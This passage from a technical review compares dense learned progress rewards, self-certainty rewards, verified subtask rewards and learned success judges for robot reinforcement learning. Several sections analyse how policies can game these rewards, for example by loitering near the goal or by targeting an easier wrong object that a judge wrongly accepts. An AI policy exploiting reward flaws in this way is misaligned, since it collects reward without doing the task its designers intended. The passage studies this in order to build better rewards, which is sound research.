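The dense reward plausibly helped because training lasted only about 20 episodes for the cups and 10 for the ball. Ten episodes give the robot at most ten yes-or-no results, whereas the progress model scores every action chunk. In simulation, PPO can collect enough successes to make up for the sparse reward's lack of detail.

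The score was less accurate on real robots, with an average error of 0.259 on recordings from DROID, the type of robot setup used here. Fang and colleagues did train the model on many kinds of failure. They made a simulated robot collide with objects, miss grasps and drop things, and lowered the target score after each failure. Without failures in the training data, the average error over all test sources rose from 0.081 to 0.131.

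Liang and colleagues limited experience even further by training policies for a small robot arm entirely from recordings, so the robot could not collect new successes. The data for putting bread in an oven consisted of 30 successful and 45 failed attempts. Robometer's score replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. Across this task and a second one on a cluttered table, policies trained with it succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either a sparse success reward or RoboReward's score.

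Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest of the three values tested. At that value, a success reward 50 steps away is discounted to 0.5% of its size, so it hardly affects the early part of an attempt. A dense score gives the algorithm a learning signal within a few steps.

### When the dense term measures the policy's confidence

Yong and colleagues use a progress model only to initialize the value network. In the later stage of training, the robot receives a true success reward of 10 and a dense reward, weighted at 0.1, for self-certainty rather than progress. The table shows success rates in percent on three simulated household tasks.

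| Task | Success reward only | Value initialization added | Self-certainty added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object | 65.2 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Find an object | 85.0 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 |

Either addition alone produces most of the gain, and using both scores at most 1.5 points higher than using the better one. Training with self-certainty also reached its best checkpoint after about 30 million steps instead of 50 million.

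The weight on self-certainty needs care, because the policy can earn this reward without making progress. With $|A|$ possible actions and a probability $\pi(i)$ for each, the reward is

$$R_{SC} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}\log\big(|A|\,\pi(i)\big)$$

The dense reward is zero when all actions are equally likely and grows as the policy concentrates on a few of them. The robot in these experiments has 20 actions. If the policy gives one action a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally, the reward is about 2 per step, or 0.2 after weighting. Fifty such steps earn as much as one success, before discounting. A policy that puts high probability on standing still could therefore earn more than one that finishes the task quickly.

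Yong and colleagues report that performance collapsed when the weight was too large. They attribute this to excess confidence overriding what the value network had learned. The calculation suggests that loitering could have contributed, but they don't describe what the robot did in those runs.

### Learned progress against verified subtasks

Yin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a learned dense score and a dense reward that is correct by construction. They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten tabletop tasks, and gave every policy the simulator's success reward. One version added Robometer's progress score, and another added rewards for verified subtasks. Both versions used the same starting policies, PPO settings and amount of practice. The success-only figures in the table come from their main comparison, which also gave all methods the same starting policies and amount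 of practice.

| Reward | GR00T-N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Success reward only | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Success and Robometer's score | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| Success and verified subtasks | 96.6% | 96.2% |

Each result is from 500 episodes. Adding Robometer's score to the success reward produced 15 more successes with GR00T-N1.5, but only two more with π0.5. SimpleVLA-RL, another method that uses only a success reward, reached 94.0% with π0.5, higher than PPO with Robometer's score. For π0.5, the choice of training algorithm mattered at least as much as the learned dense reward.

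Robometer had an advantage in this test because its training data included demonstrations and failures from these same tasks. However, Yin and colleagues matched the weight on its reward to the scale of the subtask rewards and did not report a sweep, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap.

For the subtask rewards, a language model splits each kitchen instruction into steps before training, and a program links each step to a condition that the simulator can check. On LIBERO-Long, Yin and colleagues take the conditions directly from the benchmark's definition of success. "Put the bowl in the drawer and close it" gives one condition for the bowl and another for the drawer. The intermediate rewards on this benchmark are therefore pieces of the true success signal. Completing subtask $i$ earns

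$$\lambda_i = \frac{\beta}{1 + T_i/T_i^{\text{demo}}}$$

where $T_i$ is the time since the last rewarded subtask, $T_i^{\text{demo}}$ is the average time that the subtask took in human demonstrations, and $\beta$ is 0.6. A robot that takes three times as long as the demonstrator earns 0.15 instead of 0.3.

A robot cannot earn this reward by lingering near the goal. Holding the bowl above the drawer earns nothing, even if the scene closely resembles success, because it satisfies no condition. Putting the bowl in the drawer earns the reward for that subtask once, and taking it out and putting it back earns nothing more. The total reward for $N$ subtasks never exceeds $\beta N$, regardless of how long the episode lasts. Subtasks also earn reward only when completed in order, so a robot that closes a lunch box before packing the food receives no credit for closing it.

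A separate test with GR00T-N1.5 suggests that errors in the learned scores were not the main reason they did worse. Yin and colleagues built up the subtask reward one feature at a time. A fixed reward for each subtask, without the time factor or the required order, reached 94.7% on LIBERO-Long, almost the same as the 94.2% with Robometer's score. Adding the time factor raised the result to 95.9%, and adding the required order raised it to 96.4%. Most of the advantage over Robometer therefore came from how the reward was calculated rather than from the simulator's perfect knowledge of each subtask. A closer comparison would reward Robometer's estimate only when it first passes certain levels, and give more for passing them quickly.

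### How large the subtask rewards should be

Yin and colleagues did sweep $\beta$ for their own method on the kitchen tasks, which average 2.375 subtasks each, while keeping the reward for completing the task at 2.0. For each $\beta$, the middle column shows the total subtask reward that a robot working at the demonstrators' pace would earn, as a share of the reward for completing the task.

| $\beta$ | Subtask total as a share of the success reward | Success rate |
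|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40.2% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 40.0% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 49.1% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 49.0% |
| 2.0 | 119% | 46.5% |

The smallest subtask rewards made no difference, and the two middle settings worked equally well. Even when the subtask rewards added up to more than the success reward, the policy did better than with the success reward alone. These rewards were always correct, but a learned score can be wrong, and a larger weight amplifies its errors, so the best weight for a learned score is probably lower.

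Rewarding more subtasks has a similar effect to increasing $\beta$, because the total subtask reward grows with their number. Rewarding one subtask per task raised success from 40.2% to 45.9%, and rewarding an average of five raised it to 50.4%. With 52, success fell to 37.6%, lower than with the success reward alone. A policy that completed 52 subtasks at the demonstrators' pace would earn 15.6 from them, nearly eight times the success reward.

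The timing of the rewards mattered even when their number stayed the same. Yin and colleagues kept the five subtasks but changed the simulator's checks so that almost every reward came earlier, by an average of 3.1 action chunks, or about 50 steps. For example, a robot picking up a straw was rewarded during the grasping motion, before it held the straw. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. A progress model that gives a high score as soon as the gripper gets close also rewards the robot too early, and a constant weight cannot correct the timing.

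### When a model also judges success

In all the simulated experiments above, the simulator determined whether the robot had succeeded. On real robots, one model sometimes provides both the success signal and the dense reward. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this furthest in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, VLAC, estimates changes in progress, determines when the task is done and can also control the robot.

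| Study | Dense reward | Judge of success during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | Progress score | Simulator |
| Fang and colleagues, real robot | Progress score | Not stated |
| Yin and colleagues | Robometer's score or verified subtasks | Simulator |
| Yong and colleagues | Self-certainty, with progress scores used only at the start | Simulator |
| Lee and colleagues, human rewards | None | Person |
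| Lee and colleagues, RoboReward | None, only a grade at the end | RoboReward |
| Liang and colleagues, online training | Progress score | Robometer or RoboReward |
| Zhai and colleagues | Change in progress | VLAC |

As noted earlier, a larger success bonus limits the effect of errors in the dense term, but not of errors in the success signal itself. Suppose the robot completes the task in a share $p$ of its attempts and the model recognizes a share $s$ of those successes. If the robot goes for the wrong object instead, it manages to pick it up in a share $q$ of attempts, and the model accepts a share $f$ of those as successes. The wrong object earns more success reward whenever

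$$qf > ps$$

The size of the bonus does not affect which behavior earns more of it. If a robot can complete the task 20% of the time and the model recognizes 90% of its successes, attempting the task earns 0.18 of the bonus on average. If the robot can pick up an easier, wrong object 60% of the time and the model accepts 40% of those pickups as successes, going for that object earns 0.24. These numbers are invented, but one object is often easier for a pretrained policy to reach than another.

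Using one model for both rewards makes this worse. If the model overestimates progress in a failed attempt, it is also likely to misjudge the attempt as a success, so the robot can receive both a high dense reward and the success bonus for the same failed attempt.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer and RoboReward in this situation on a real arm, with DSRL and π0. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, success at moving a bowl onto a table had risen from 20% to 85% (17 of 20 trials) with Robometer and to 55% (11 of 20) with RoboReward. On the two-stage task with the corn and the pot, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

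RoboReward's many false detections on the bowl task, reported earlier, help explain the gap. On the two-stage task, the pretrained policy tended to drop the corn near the pot instead of into it. RoboReward often gave this its top grade, and the program moved on to the lid. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in other parts of the dish rack.

The comparison doesn't show how much either dense score contributed. Each model supplied both the dense reward and the success judgement, so a better success detector alone could have produced the difference. No run used a true success reward without a dense term. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because it had to score unfinished episodes. Robometer had a perfect record on the bowl task but often accepted the wrong drawer, so its detector may not be reliable on other tasks.

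Lee and colleagues used RoboReward as it was trained, to give a single grade at the end of each episode. They compared it with the human rewards described above and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's general vision-language model for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
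| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The policies trained on the person's success-or-failure labels did better on both tasks than those trained on RoboReward's grades, which distinguish five levels of progress. The difference was five trials on the toy task but only two on the drawer task. Together, the results suggest that accuracy mattered more than the extra detail. Lee and colleagues did not combine the human labels with RoboReward's grades, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the grades would have helped when added to a correct success reward.

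Small differences in average accuracy can matter a lot. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark of 2,831 episodes, RoboReward's grades were off by an average of 0.67 on a 1-to-5 scale, and Gemini's by 0.91. Some of Gemini's errors during training were the kind that encourages loitering, such as giving the top grade to a robot that held the monkey above the towel without putting it down. Gemini also gave the top grade to an attempt that left the drawer closed, but only 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

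When Zhai and colleagues trained with VLAC, success on four real manipulation tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Human help during training made learning about 50% more efficient and raised final success to as much as 100%. A robot can therefore improve without a true success signal, at least on these tasks.

VLAC's training labels explain part of how it discourages stalling. In a demonstration of length $T$, the label for moving from frame $i$ to a frame $\Delta t$ later is the share of the remaining task completed in between:

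$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

If a demonstration has 100 frames, moving one frame ahead gives a reward of 0.02 when 50 frames remain and 0.2 when five remain, so the reward increases towards the end of the task. A robot that goes back and forth loses reward overall. Moving from frame 50 to frame 60 adds 0.20, but moving back subtracts 0.25, because fewer frames remain at frame 60. This holds only as far as the model's estimates match its labels.

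The completion labels are less helpful just before success. Zhai and colleagues labelled frames in the first 80% of a demonstration as unfinished and frames in the last 5% as finished. They left out the frames in between because they could not tell exactly when the task was complete. This avoids wrong labels, but the omitted frames often show the object almost in place, where a robot is most likely to stall. Designers who use a detector trained on these labels should test it on near misses from the robot's own attempts.

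On a real robot, getting a true success signal may take less work than it seems. Liang and colleagues still needed a person to reset the scene between episodes, and that person could have recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 6,000 steps amount to at least 86 episodes, so a person had to make somewhat more than 86 yes-or-no judgements per task. The designer can use those labels for the success bonus, so that it rewards only real successes, and still add a learned dense score.
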